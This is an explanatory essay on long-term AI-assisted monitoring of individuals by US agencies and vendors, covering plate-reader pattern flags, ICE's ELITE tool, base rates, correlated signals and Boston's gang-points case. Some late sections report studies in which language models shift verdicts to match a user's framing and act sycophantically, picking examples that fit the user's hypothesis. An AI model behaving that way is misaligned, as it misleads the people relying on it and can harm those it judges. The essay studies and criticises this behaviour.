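# Long-term AI monitoring of individuals and the problem of accumulated suspicion

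## What accumulated suspicion is and how a record builds up

Accumulated suspicion is suspicion of a person based on many weak signals collected over time, none of which would justify action alone. A signal is a recorded fact, such as a trip, a payment or a contact, that someone treats as pointing towards wrongdoing. Police have long recorded such facts about people they already had a reason to watch. American agencies now also store them about millions of people without any such reason, and use software to search these records for anyone who looks unusual.

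*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recounts a traffic stop in September 2025. Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, was between jobs and on a road trip. She had driven through Oregon, Texas and Louisiana and was on her way from New Orleans to Florida when an officer pulled her over. He told her that she had stayed in the left lane too long, then asked where she had been. When she said New Orleans, he wanted proof, and he relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He told her that he was with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He invited her into his car to see the screen, which showed a heat map of the United States with circles where cameras had photographed her plate.

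The account rests on Knowles's memory, and she was unsure of the officer's exact words. Stanley thinks the tip may have come from a Border Patrol programme. But her story matches what court records show about other stops. The officer told her he had suspected a lie about New Orleans because his system showed no hits there. She had been there, but the cameras had missed her. Both the places where cameras had recorded her and a place where they had not counted against her, and she was cleared by a piece of paper she happened to have kept. Every drive on the map was legal. Anyone judging such a system must decide how much a record of lawful acts can prove when it grows with the number of cameras as well as with what the driver does.

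### Collecting

The Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the best documented of these systems. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes its licence plate programme and draws on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government documents. Cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and stores it with the location. Some cameras can also photograph the driver's face.

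When CBP got authority for the programme in 2017, it wrote that hidden cameras would be removed once the investigation that called for them had ended, but some have become permanent. The agency often hides them in yellow and orange roadwork barrels. In October 2025 a photographer visited the sites listed in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the equipment still in place. One camera in greater Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, outside the 100-mile zone where the agency usually works.

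Much of the data comes from cameras that the Border Patrol does not own. It can search a national network of license plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and since 2020 it has been allowed to use private companies' readers. For a time it could search at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through Flock Safety, the largest of these companies. Flock's network has grown to some 120,000 cameras, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. A federal grant scheme, Operation Stonegarden, pays local police to buy readers, and the Border Patrol connects some of those to its own computers. In 2025 Congress gave the scheme $450 million for four years, up from $342 million over the previous four.

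Exposure, meaning how much of a person's life the system observes, depends heavily on where that person lives and drives. Someone who commutes past six license plate readers a day gives the system far more chances to record a signal than someone who walks to work, regardless of whether either is guilty of anything.

Payments are a second stream, and the public knows much less about it. DHS has units that study Americans' financial activity, but CBP has refused to disclose how it obtained the records, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*. Home addresses are a third stream. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, gets them from many sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026. People gave the health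 department their addresses for reasons unrelated to immigration enforcement.

### Combining

An officer learns almost nothing from a single sighting of a car, but the sighting becomes more informative when someone links it to other sightings and other kinds of records.

People combine some of this information by hand. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of WhatsApp messages from a group called Northwest Highway, in which Border Patrol agents and Texas sheriffs' deputies traded tips about drivers. Members shared home addresses and social media profiles of US citizens, and one posted a photograph of a driver's licence. The Border Patrol could also tell members whether a car was a rental and whether its driver worked for a ride-hailing service.

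Flock has built software that does this work by itself. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (August 2026), two WIRED reporters reconstructed the tool, OS Investigate, from files that Flock's login pages had exposed. The tool can connect plate scans to police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases, then attach a name, an address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. The reporters saw the prompts and search forms but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so their account shows what an officer can ask for but reveals much less about what Flock would block.

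ICE combines records using ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool developed by the software company Palantir. It shows officers a map of possible deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a score for how reliable that person's address is, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. A federal law on computer matching may apply. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), the law requires agencies that share data for a "matching program" to have a formal agreement. It also requires that people get notice and a chance to verify the information before an agency acts against them. The researchers found no public record of such an agreement for ELITE, but they say too little is public to settle whether ELITE counts as a matching program.

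### Flagging

A flag is an output that singles a person out for attention, and the threshold is the score or number of signals that triggers it. No agency has published a threshold for any of the systems discussed here.

Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol's software looks for an abnormal "pattern of life" in a vehicle's movements and passes any it finds to a human for inspection. The agency set its own criteria, which include short trips to the border region, driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and seeming to avoid official checkpoints. The reporters could not find out what the software treats as a quick turnaround or an odd route, so a defence lawyer arguing that a client's trip was ordinary has nothing to compare it with.

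Flock sells pattern alerts to local police. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) drew attention to them in July 2025. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reported that one feature, "Multi-State Insights", alerts police when cameras detect a suspect vehicle in several states, and that others pick out vehicles that often appear together or that turn up at multiple locations. OS Investigate goes much further. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The Next Web explains that for those 14, an officer enters a place, a time and a type of movement, and gets back the matching cars or people. One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which would match both a shoplifting crew and a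 family shopping in the week before Christmas. Another is for finding people whom police have arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them.

The financial flags come from DHS units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified one in the Border Patrol's Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and one in its Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. His evidence includes a DHS document that a driver, Kyle William Olson, received during his criminal case. In it, an agent named Matthew Phelps wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* quotes those words and adds that Phelps also reviewed Olson's earlier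 arrests and criminal history. The public does not know which payments made up the pattern.

ELITE's address confidence score is an estimate of whether a person lives at an address, so a high score is not evidence that the person has done anything. The score still contributes to suspicion because officers treat a cluster of likely addresses on the map as a reason to go to a neighbourhood, and people who merely live there come under suspicion too.

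### Acting

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small trucking company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. In February 2025 he was heading south through Kingsville, Texas, with packages from South Carolina when a local officer stopped him for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Tau and Burke found from police and court records that the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. He agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband. The officer arrested him anyway, on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime, because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said it came from customers who are used to paying that way. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money, the truck and the trailer. His employer estimates spending $20,000 on lawyers. His route was one signal and the cash added another, but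 neither became evidence of a crime.

Alek Schott, a Houston man whom deputies stopped in 2022 after a similar tip about an overnight trip, has since won a jury verdict.

By contrast, when a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant stopped Olson on Interstate 90 in May 2026, citing an obstructed licence plate, the car did contain marijuana edibles, cuttings and hash oil. Olson told Cox that he worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking the marijuana home to Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. A supporter of the programme could fairly call that a correct flag. But the public mostly learns of these tips by chance or through court cases. An officer happened to tell Knowles about hers, the details of Schott's came out in his own lawsuit, and Olson's appeared in his defence papers. Nobody can work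 out a success rate from cases found this way.

ICE acts on a larger scale. In an Oregon lawsuit, a deportation officer testified that a raid the court was reviewing had come from an "ELITE lead". He compared the app to Google Maps and said, "It tells you how many people are living in this area." *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (Yoder, 2026) records that the court granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026 and that the government appealed in April.

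### What AI changes

Not all of this is AI as people now use the word. Schott was stopped in 2022, and former officials say the Border Patrol began using pattern recognition about a decade ago. The document in the Olson case describes an agent reviewing databases, but CBP will not discuss its methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work software did. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have a documented role in ELITE and in Flock's newer tools.

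The most obvious contribution of language models is that software can now read free text. ICE officers used to search rap sheets and warrants by hand for addresses, and in ELITE a language model extracts them. ICE also uses a language model to summarise tips the public sends through its website, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, so an analyst can see the main points before reading the message. A tip may be a stranger's accusation or the result of a grudge. It harms few people in a filing cabinet, but once software can read it and match it to a name, an address and a car, it can be added to the other signals in a person's record.

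Police can also search Flock's images and records in ordinary language, using a tool the company announced in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). An officer no longer needs a database specialist to join two data sets. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, told WIRED that asking a model whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce different results from telling it to find some. The software carries warnings about possible mistakes.

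The low cost of monitoring matters as much as the ability to read the data. Following one driver for a month used to take a team of officers, so police did it only when they had a reason. A plate reader can photograph another thousand cars at almost no extra cost, and software can then check them all against the same pattern. This leads to Stanley's main objection, which is that police once used plate data to investigate existing suspects and now use it to generate suspicion where none existed. Laperruque, of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, calls the result "synthetic suspicion".

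The best reply to this came from a former Border Patrol official, who told Tau and Burke, in effect, that agents have always formed hunches about which cars and routes smugglers use and then looked for a traffic offence that would let them stop the car. He saw the cameras as a more sophisticated way of doing the same. He is partly right, and the old hunches were also subject to error and prejudice. But an agent at the roadside could act only on the cars that passed him and could be asked in court what he had seen, whereas the officer in Oregon had an answer from a system whose data he did not know.

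### What the agencies and vendors answer

CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said it does so lawfully and under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", and that it may operate anywhere in the United States. It declined to describe the operations, citing national security. It also declined to say what activity the financial teams monitor or whether they obtain warrants.

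Flock says that its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025, and that more than 40% of the customers it surveyed said Flock had a part in at least half of their stolen-car recoveries. These are the company's own figures, though there is little reason to doubt that plate readers find stolen cars. The figures don't show how well pattern alerts work, because they don't separate alerts about drivers nobody was looking for from searches for stolen cars, which start from a known plate and a known crime. Flock says it built Multi-State Insights to uncover human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised retail theft. A spokesperson said that OS Investigate is still in development with a small group of police partners and may change before any wider release. The company did not dispute the features that WIRED described.

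In November 2025 Flock said that it had paused its pilot programmes with CBP "for now". In August 2026 it cut the default time it keeps records to seven days, and promised that by the end of the year officers would have to attach case codes to their searches. Deleting records sooner limits how long a record can grow inside Flock's system, but it doesn't affect copies already in a police case file.

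The parties disagree about basic facts concerning ELITE. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant to find places where many people might be detained. The company says its older work for ICE supports investigations into human smuggling and drug trafficking. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the entry on ELITE in its public inventory of AI uses, similarly describes the output as "normalized address data", which officers review and validate before they act. The wording matters because, under a White House memo, a use of AI is high-impact and needs stricter safeguards when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. FedScoop found that DHS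 had put ELITE among 46 uses that it presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

The Oregon testimony is hard to reconcile with this. Palantir and the officer may both be right, one about the tool's design and the other about how he used it, but a court or an auditor has to judge the tool by its use. An officer who does not know where a score comes from cannot have validated its source. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the tool comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. The government has published no privacy assessment for it.

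Developers' own policies are a possible but so far weak check on this monitoring. In its letter, Palantir says that it is building no master database of citizens, considers such a project at odds with its values, and has no contract with CBP, though it has not ruled out working for CBP in future. It also says its platforms keep a permanent log of all activity, which investigators can use after a suspected abuse. Its contracts are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot see which of these statements are binding. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in a published reply that Palantir had named no specific lawful basis for using data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. DHS describes ELITE's language models only as commercially available and does not name their makers, so the public cannot check whether the makers' terms of use permit this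 work.

### Base rate, false positive rate and hit rate

Whether flags like these are worth acting on depends on three numbers, which people often confuse. Suppose that a system watches 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are drug couriers, the system's targets. The base rate is the share of the monitored population who are targets, here 0.01%. Suppose also that the system flags 99% of the couriers and 1% of the innocent people. That 1% is the false positive rate.

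| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The hit rate is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged: 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. About 99 of every 100 people with a flag have done nothing. A salesman could still call this system 99% accurate, and he would be telling the truth about how it treats each group. The officer at the car window needs the hit rate. In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of targets flagged and f the false positive rate,

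hit rate = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

The low base rate is the main reason so few flags are right. If 10,000 of the million were couriers, the same system would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 innocent people, and half the flags would be right. Greenwood reports an ACLU claim that less than 1% of the vehicles that plate readers scan have any link to wrongdoing. That figure comes from an advocacy group. It covers every kind of wrongdoing, so the base rate for a particular crime such as drug smuggling must be lower still.

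However, a former agent who worked on the Border Patrol's pattern programme in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. To reach 85% in the example above, the software could wrongly flag only about 17 of the 999,900 innocent people, or one in 57,000. Driving patterns are unlikely to distinguish smugglers from innocent drivers that accurately. He may have meant only the cars that agents chose to stop after a closer look, on roads where smuggling is common. A rate that high is possible in those cases. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that came from plate patterns alone.

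CBP could settle the matter by counting its flags and stops and recording what each stop found. Senator Markey's office (2025) asked the agency for this data in November, along with its accuracy tests and the number of flags that later proved wrong.

### The American legal standards

Under American law, what police may do depends on how much they know. On a hunch, they may follow a car on a public road or ask questions that the driver is free to ignore. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest crime. An arrest or a search warrant requires the higher standard of probable cause, meaning facts that make it fairly probable that the person committed a crime or that the place holds evidence of one. Police also need probable cause to search a car without the driver's permission, though the ACLU of Maine points out that intimidated drivers often give it. Conviction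 requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A court order against the Border Patrol in California applies the two middle standards. According to the ACLU of Southern California, it requires agents to have reasonable suspicion that people are in the country unlawfully before stopping them, and probable cause to believe they are likely to flee before arresting them without a warrant.

A traffic offence gives police a separate ground for a stop, without suspicion of anything else. In a pretext stop, the officer uses a minor offence to hide the real reason. Officers used such pretexts to stop Knowles for driving in the left lane, Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 in a 45 zone and Olson for an obstructed plate, so they did not have to explain at the roadside why a pattern of trips or payments amounted to reasonable suspicion.

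## Deciding how much each signal should count

A judge or auditor assessing a driver's trips and payments needs a way to weigh each signal, and then to weigh them together. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the signal's frequency among the guilty divided by its frequency among the innocent. If 20% of drug couriers near the border drive a rental car, compared with 10% of innocent drivers there, a rental car has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that its driver is a courier. A signal that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should count for nothing, even if it looks suspicious.

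### The case for adding weak signals up

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the ratios of independent signals multiply:

odds after the signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

The odds of guilt before any signals come from the base rate. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and each signal doubles the odds, the probability of guilt is about 1% after ten signals, 57% after 17 and 91% after 20.

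The best argument for long-term monitoring is that many weak signals can add up to strong evidence, and the arithmetic is sound. A careful smuggler may never do one thing that gives him away, so adding up small things may be the only way to catch him. Forensic DNA matching works the same way, though people sometimes object that innocent facts stay innocent however many are collected. Many people share any one marker in a DNA profile, but a full match is strong evidence because analysts multiply the likelihood ratios of many markers.

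Forensic scientists picked genetic markers that people inherit almost independently, and they know from population samples how common each one is. CBP has not published how common rental cars, backcountry roads and short trips to the border are, or whether they occur independently of one another.

How police came to look at a person also matters. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, recounts a dispute of more than twenty years among forensic statisticians about searches of DNA databases. Stockmarr argued that searching a large database makes a coincidental match more likely. Balding argued that the likelihood ratio counts just as much however police found the match. For driving patterns they can both be right, because the search changes the starting odds but not the ratios. If an informant's tip puts the chance that a driver is a courier at 1 in 10,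 doubling the odds four times makes guilt more likely than not. A driver whom software picked out of all the traffic starts at the base rate, so the odds must double 17 times. Pollanen adds that chance matches in DNA searches are extremely rare, whereas a system that counts matches across thousands of everyday attributes produces many coincidences.

### When signals share a cause

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether a person is guilty, seeing one signal doesn't help you predict the next. Driving signals rarely meet that condition. Suppose a woman's mother falls ill in a Texas border town. The woman makes short trips to the region, rents a car because her own is unreliable, takes the back road to her mother's house and withdraws cash to pay a carer. Over a winter the system records 17 signals, all with the same innocent cause. Together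 they should count as one signal, which raises the probability that she is a courier from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. A system that multiplies all 17 would put it at 57%.

Most real records fall somewhere between full independence and a single cause. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish that converts a number of correlated readings, n, into the number of independent readings that would hold the same information:

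effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between pairs of readings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With 17 signals and a modest correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about four, and four doublings bring the woman's probability to roughly 1 in 6,000. More signals would hardly change this, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is five here. Kish's formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide for evidence, but it gives a defence lawyer a reason to ask how strongly these signals go together among innocent people.

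For repeated readings of the same person over time, Pollanen's similar rule of thumb is to divide the number of readings by twice the time over which they stay correlated. A thousand hourly positions that stay correlated for ten hours hold about as much information as 50 independent ones.

### The checks that found nothing

A hits-only record stores every signal against a person but omits the checks that found nothing, which are also evidence. Suppose a signal turns up in 20% of checks on guilty people and 10% of checks on innocent people. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds of guilt, and an empty check has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which lowers them by a ninth.

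That is a small reduction, but empty checks are much more common than hits. After 100 checks, an innocent person has about 10 hits and 90 empty checks. The hits raise the odds of guilt 1,024-fold and the empty checks lower them about 40,000-fold, so the full record lowers the odds about 39-fold. A guilty person has about 20 hits after 100 checks, and the full record raises the odds about 85-fold. The full record separates the two people well, but counting only the hits raises the odds for both.

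The same ten hits can therefore mean very different things, depending on how many checks produced them:

| Checks | Hits | Odds of guilt, counting every check | Odds of guilt, counting hits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | up 315-fold | up 1,024-fold |
| 50 | 10 | up 9-fold | up 1,024-fold |
| 100 | 10 | down 39-fold | up 1,024-fold |

If a system records only hits, a person's apparent odds of guilt can only rise, and they rise faster the more often the system checks that person. An innocent driver whom the system checks once a week would collect 17 hits in a little over three years, which would give an apparent 57% chance of guilt. An auditor who cannot recover the checks that found nothing can still compare a person's hits with the number expected for an innocent person checked equally often.

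A check that finds nothing counts in a person's favour only if the system would have caught the signal had it been there. The officer who doubted that Grace Knowles had been to New Orleans overlooked this.

Some agencies have told officers to disregard results that point away from guilt. Laperruque quotes a Chicago Police Department training slide on facial recognition: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." He also cites Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said ICE officials had told him that a match in their face-scanning app is "definitive". By Thompson's account, an officer may then ignore a birth certificate that shows the person is American. A genuine birth certificate is much stronger evidence of citizenship than most signals in these systems are of what they are meant to indicate.

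### How one fact becomes several

Agencies copy each other's records, and a copy can look like corroboration. Suppose a database stored both the Border Patrol's request to stop Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, the truck driver in Kingsville, and the stop itself. It would hold two entries from two agencies, but both would come from the same suspicion. If an analyst gives each entry a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds quadruple when they should only double. Someone therefore has to trace each entry back to the person who made the original observation before the analyst multiplies the ratios.

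A score can also produce the events that raise it. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that began in 2011, gave people five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having a prior arrest with a handgun, and having violent crime on their record. It added one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Each police area put its 12 highest scorers on a list, so there was no fixed threshold, and even a quiet area would have had 12 "chronic offenders". Officers then received bulletins on these people, partly as a list of whom to seek out, and a resulting stop could add another point to the person's score.

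When officers stop a man because he is on a list, the stop has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since whether they find him has little to do with his guilt. The gang points raise a similar problem, because if police had labelled someone a gang member because of earlier contacts, those contacts were counted again.

The loop was part of the programme's design, but there is little evidence that it ran often. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that most people on the lists had few or no contacts with police, and that officers often reported that they could not find them. Department staff told the office that a contact counted only if the underlying incident involved a gun, but no document it received defined the term. The bulletins warned officers not to treat them as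 grounds for a stop or an arrest without additional specific facts. The department scrapped LASER in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020). A false gang label would have added five points to a person's score under the LASER rules.

### One model reading every document

When an agency uses a language model to read its documents, as ICE does, the same model may read much of a person's file. If it mistakes a nickname for a gang's name, it will probably do so in every report that contains the nickname, so ten reports would produce ten apparent signals from one error. Running the same model again will not help much. A second model from another company would be a better check only if the two make different mistakes.

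Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. The paper also tested 20 models on rating how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to judging a person from a file. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so better models should make fewer errors but will be worse at catching each other's.

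They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so error does not explain the whole gap. Still, when one agency's model is wrong about someone, the next agency's model may not correct the mistake.

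Kohli measured the loss by asking nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another and comparing their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under Kish's formula. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. Nine equally accurate but independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed, or odds of about 10,000 to 1. An analyst who treated the panel's agreement as nine separate confirmations would overstate the odds about a thousandfold. Neither study used police reports, and newer models have since overtaken those tested.

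### Asking a model about a suspicion

Experiments in other fields support Chad Marlow's warning that the wording of a request changes what a model finds. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical computer code and changed only the text around it. Some versions used alarming or reassuring instructions, and others told the model that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. All eight models changed some verdicts. On the researchers' measure of how far verdicts shifted, the average was 33% for the wording of the task and 24% for the earlier verdict.

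The alarming cues made the models flag more of the flawed code and more of the sound code, by nearly the same amount, so the models got no better at finding flaws. They often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without being able to identify the flaw. Suppose an officer tells a model that a man is a suspected smuggler, and the model then describes his trips as suspicious. If a model responds to people's records as these did to code, its answer partly repeats what the officer told it, and an analyst who files it as a new signal counts the officer's suspicion twice.

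*FramingQA* (2026) reports a similar weakness with factual questions. Given the same evidence, models answered inconsistently when the question assumed something false. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, discusses the risk to police work from systems that tailor their answers to a user's point of view, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that when an assistant picks examples that fit its user's hypothesis, even a perfectly rational user is likely to grow surer of a wrong belief, because the assistant leaves out the data that would conflict with it.

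The closest evidence on criminal cases comes from *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), which collected 3,412 real South Korean judgments that ended in acquittal. Written judgments tend to present the facts as the prosecution saw them, and a model specialised in predicting verdicts predicted guilty verdicts for 83% of these acquitted people. Jeong and Lee then had a small general-purpose model act as both judge and defence lawyer, with the lawyer looking for reasonable doubt at each stage of the reasoning. This setup predicted guilty verdicts for 17% of them.

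On a separate benchmark, Jeong and Lee also counted the guilty people whom the system let go, which makes it possible to calculate how strong its guilty verdict was as evidence. Without the lawyer, the system returned that verdict for 96% of the guilty and 53% of the innocent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. With the lawyer, the figures were 66% and 11%, a ratio of about 6. The verdict became much stronger evidence, but the system cleared a third of the guilty instead of 4%. The models were far smaller than today's best, and many of the innocent cases in the benchmark were rewritten guilty ones. But an agency could run the same test on its own software to learn how much weight to give its flags.

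### Boston's gang points

Adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if each signal's points are proportional to the logarithm of its ratio. A points system can therefore weigh signals sensibly if someone has measured the ratios. Immigration officers used a points checklist in 2025 to pick out Venezuelans for deportation under the Alien Enemies Act. Boston police had used one for years to decide who was in a gang, and the federal appeals court for the First Circuit examined it in *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022).

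Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador in 2015, aged sixteen, and later applied for asylum. He said that members of MS-13, a violent gang, had beaten him and threatened to kill him because he was an evangelical Christian. The government answered with a file that described him as a "verified" member of MS-13. Under the Boston rule of 2017, six points made someone a gang associate and ten made him a member. A contact with a known member or associate earned two points and a gang tattoo eight. Diaz Ortiz had 21 points, all from contacts:

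| Date | What police recorded | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | Smoking marijuana in an alley with another teenager | 2 | 2 |
| 13 September 2017 | Smoking marijuana on some steps with a "known" member | 2 | 4 |
| 28 November 2017 | A student in a mask, listed as a member, walked up to his group | 5 | 9 |
| 3 April 2018 | Skipping school and smoking marijuana in a park with a listed member | 2 | 11 |
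| 28 May 2018 | "Loitering" with three teenagers whom the officer took to be members | 2 | 13 |
| 1 June 2018 | Two contacts, one outside a friend's building and one in a stop over a suspected warrant | 4 | 17 |
| 21 June 2018 | Sitting in a stadium after hours with four teenagers, three of them listed | 2 | 19 |
| 1 August 2018 | Leaving a park with two teenagers, a bicycle chain and padlock in his backpack | 2 | 21 |

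The total is right, but several entries are hard to justify. He got points for the first contact although the report did not call his companion a gang member. The school contact earned five points, while similar contacts earned two. On 3 April an officer wrote that he was already a verified member, though he had nine points and was at most an associate. During the warrant stop on 1 June, officers checked the teenagers' names for outstanding warrants and found none, but he still got two points.

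No one explained to the immigration courts how the department had chosen the points or the threshold. Suppose that 1 in 100 teenagers in the neighbourhood was a gang member. Five contacts, or ten points, would make membership more likely than not only if each contact were independent of the others and about two and a half times as common among members as among non-members. Contacts with the same circle of friends are not independent, because officers who see a boy with his friends in May will probably see him with them in June, whether or not any of them is in a gang.

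The gang labels on those friends were uncertain too. Several reports listed them as members because the database did, and the First Circuit presumed that the same points system had put them in the database. Thomas Nolan, a retired Boston police lieutenant, raised this problem for the defence. The Board of Immigration Appeals replied that Diaz Ortiz had associated with known gang members, and the court called that reasoning circular.

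The federal memo in his file repeated the error. It gave four grounds for calling him a member (the Boston verification, contacts with members, a gang weapon and time spent in gang areas), all drawn from the same set of local police reports. Boston's rule also allowed this kind of double counting, since it gave nine points to anyone another law enforcement agency had already validated. That person needed only one more point, available for "Information Not Covered by Other Selection Criteria", to be classified as a member.

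The weapon was the bicycle chain. A federal agent had noted that MS-13 members commonly carry chains with locks, and a news article in the record supported him. A likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often teenagers who are not in a gang carry them, and it is ordinary for a cyclist to have a bicycle lock in a backpack. Diaz Ortiz said he had lent a friend his bicycle and swapped locks with him. The immigration judge did not believe him and cited the "plethora" of gang evidence in the file. The judge thus used the database to reject an innocent explanation for the chain, and the chain then served as evidence that Diaz Ortiz was in a gang.

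The court held, by four votes to three, that substantial evidence did not support the finding against his credibility, and sent the case back for new proceedings. It called the points system "erratic". It also said the contact reports should not have been in the database, because federal rules for shared criminal intelligence require reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. It did not forbid all use of the police reports or decide whether the government had violated his right to due process. The government had deported him to El Salvador in July 2019, according to his brief.

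Judge Lynch, joined by Chief Judge Howard, dissented. An appeals court must uphold an immigration judge's finding of fact if any reasonable judge could have reached it, and she thought this finding easily met that standard. Diaz Ortiz had testified that he travelled only by train, then explained the chain by saying he had a bicycle, though neither the immigration judge nor the board had mentioned either statement. He had a chance to answer the file, but did not dispute that the encounters took place or ask to question the officers. He denied knowing that his companions were in the gang, but never denied that they were, and his own expert had said only that it was "possible" police had mislabelled them. Judge Gelpí, also dissenting, was troubled by the database and by the lack of any way to challenge an entry, but thought an asylum appeal was the wrong place to address those problems.

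The dissent has a strong argument about how far an appeals court should defer, but a weaker one about what the evidence was worth. The board may not have mentioned points, but it quoted "VERIFIED", the label the points produced. Diaz Ortiz also could not easily have proved that his friends were not in a gang, and the majority held that the government had the burden of showing that they were.

Boston had changed its rule by then, though the threshold is still ten points. Since June 2021, contact reports alone have not been enough to list someone, an analyst and a supervisor have had to review each submission, and another agency's validation has counted only if its process is at least as rigorous as Boston's.

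## Calculating how many innocent people will be flagged over the years

Some innocent people will show even a well-chosen signal by chance, and a system that keeps checking them gives chance more opportunities. Suppose software checks every driver once a week and wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 1,000 each time. Over ten years it checks each driver 520 times. If the checks are independent of one another, the share of innocent people it flags at least once is

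share flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the false positive rate of one check and n is the number of checks. That comes to 5% after one year, 41% after ten and 65% after twenty. To keep the ten-year figure down to 1%, each weekly check could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 52,000.

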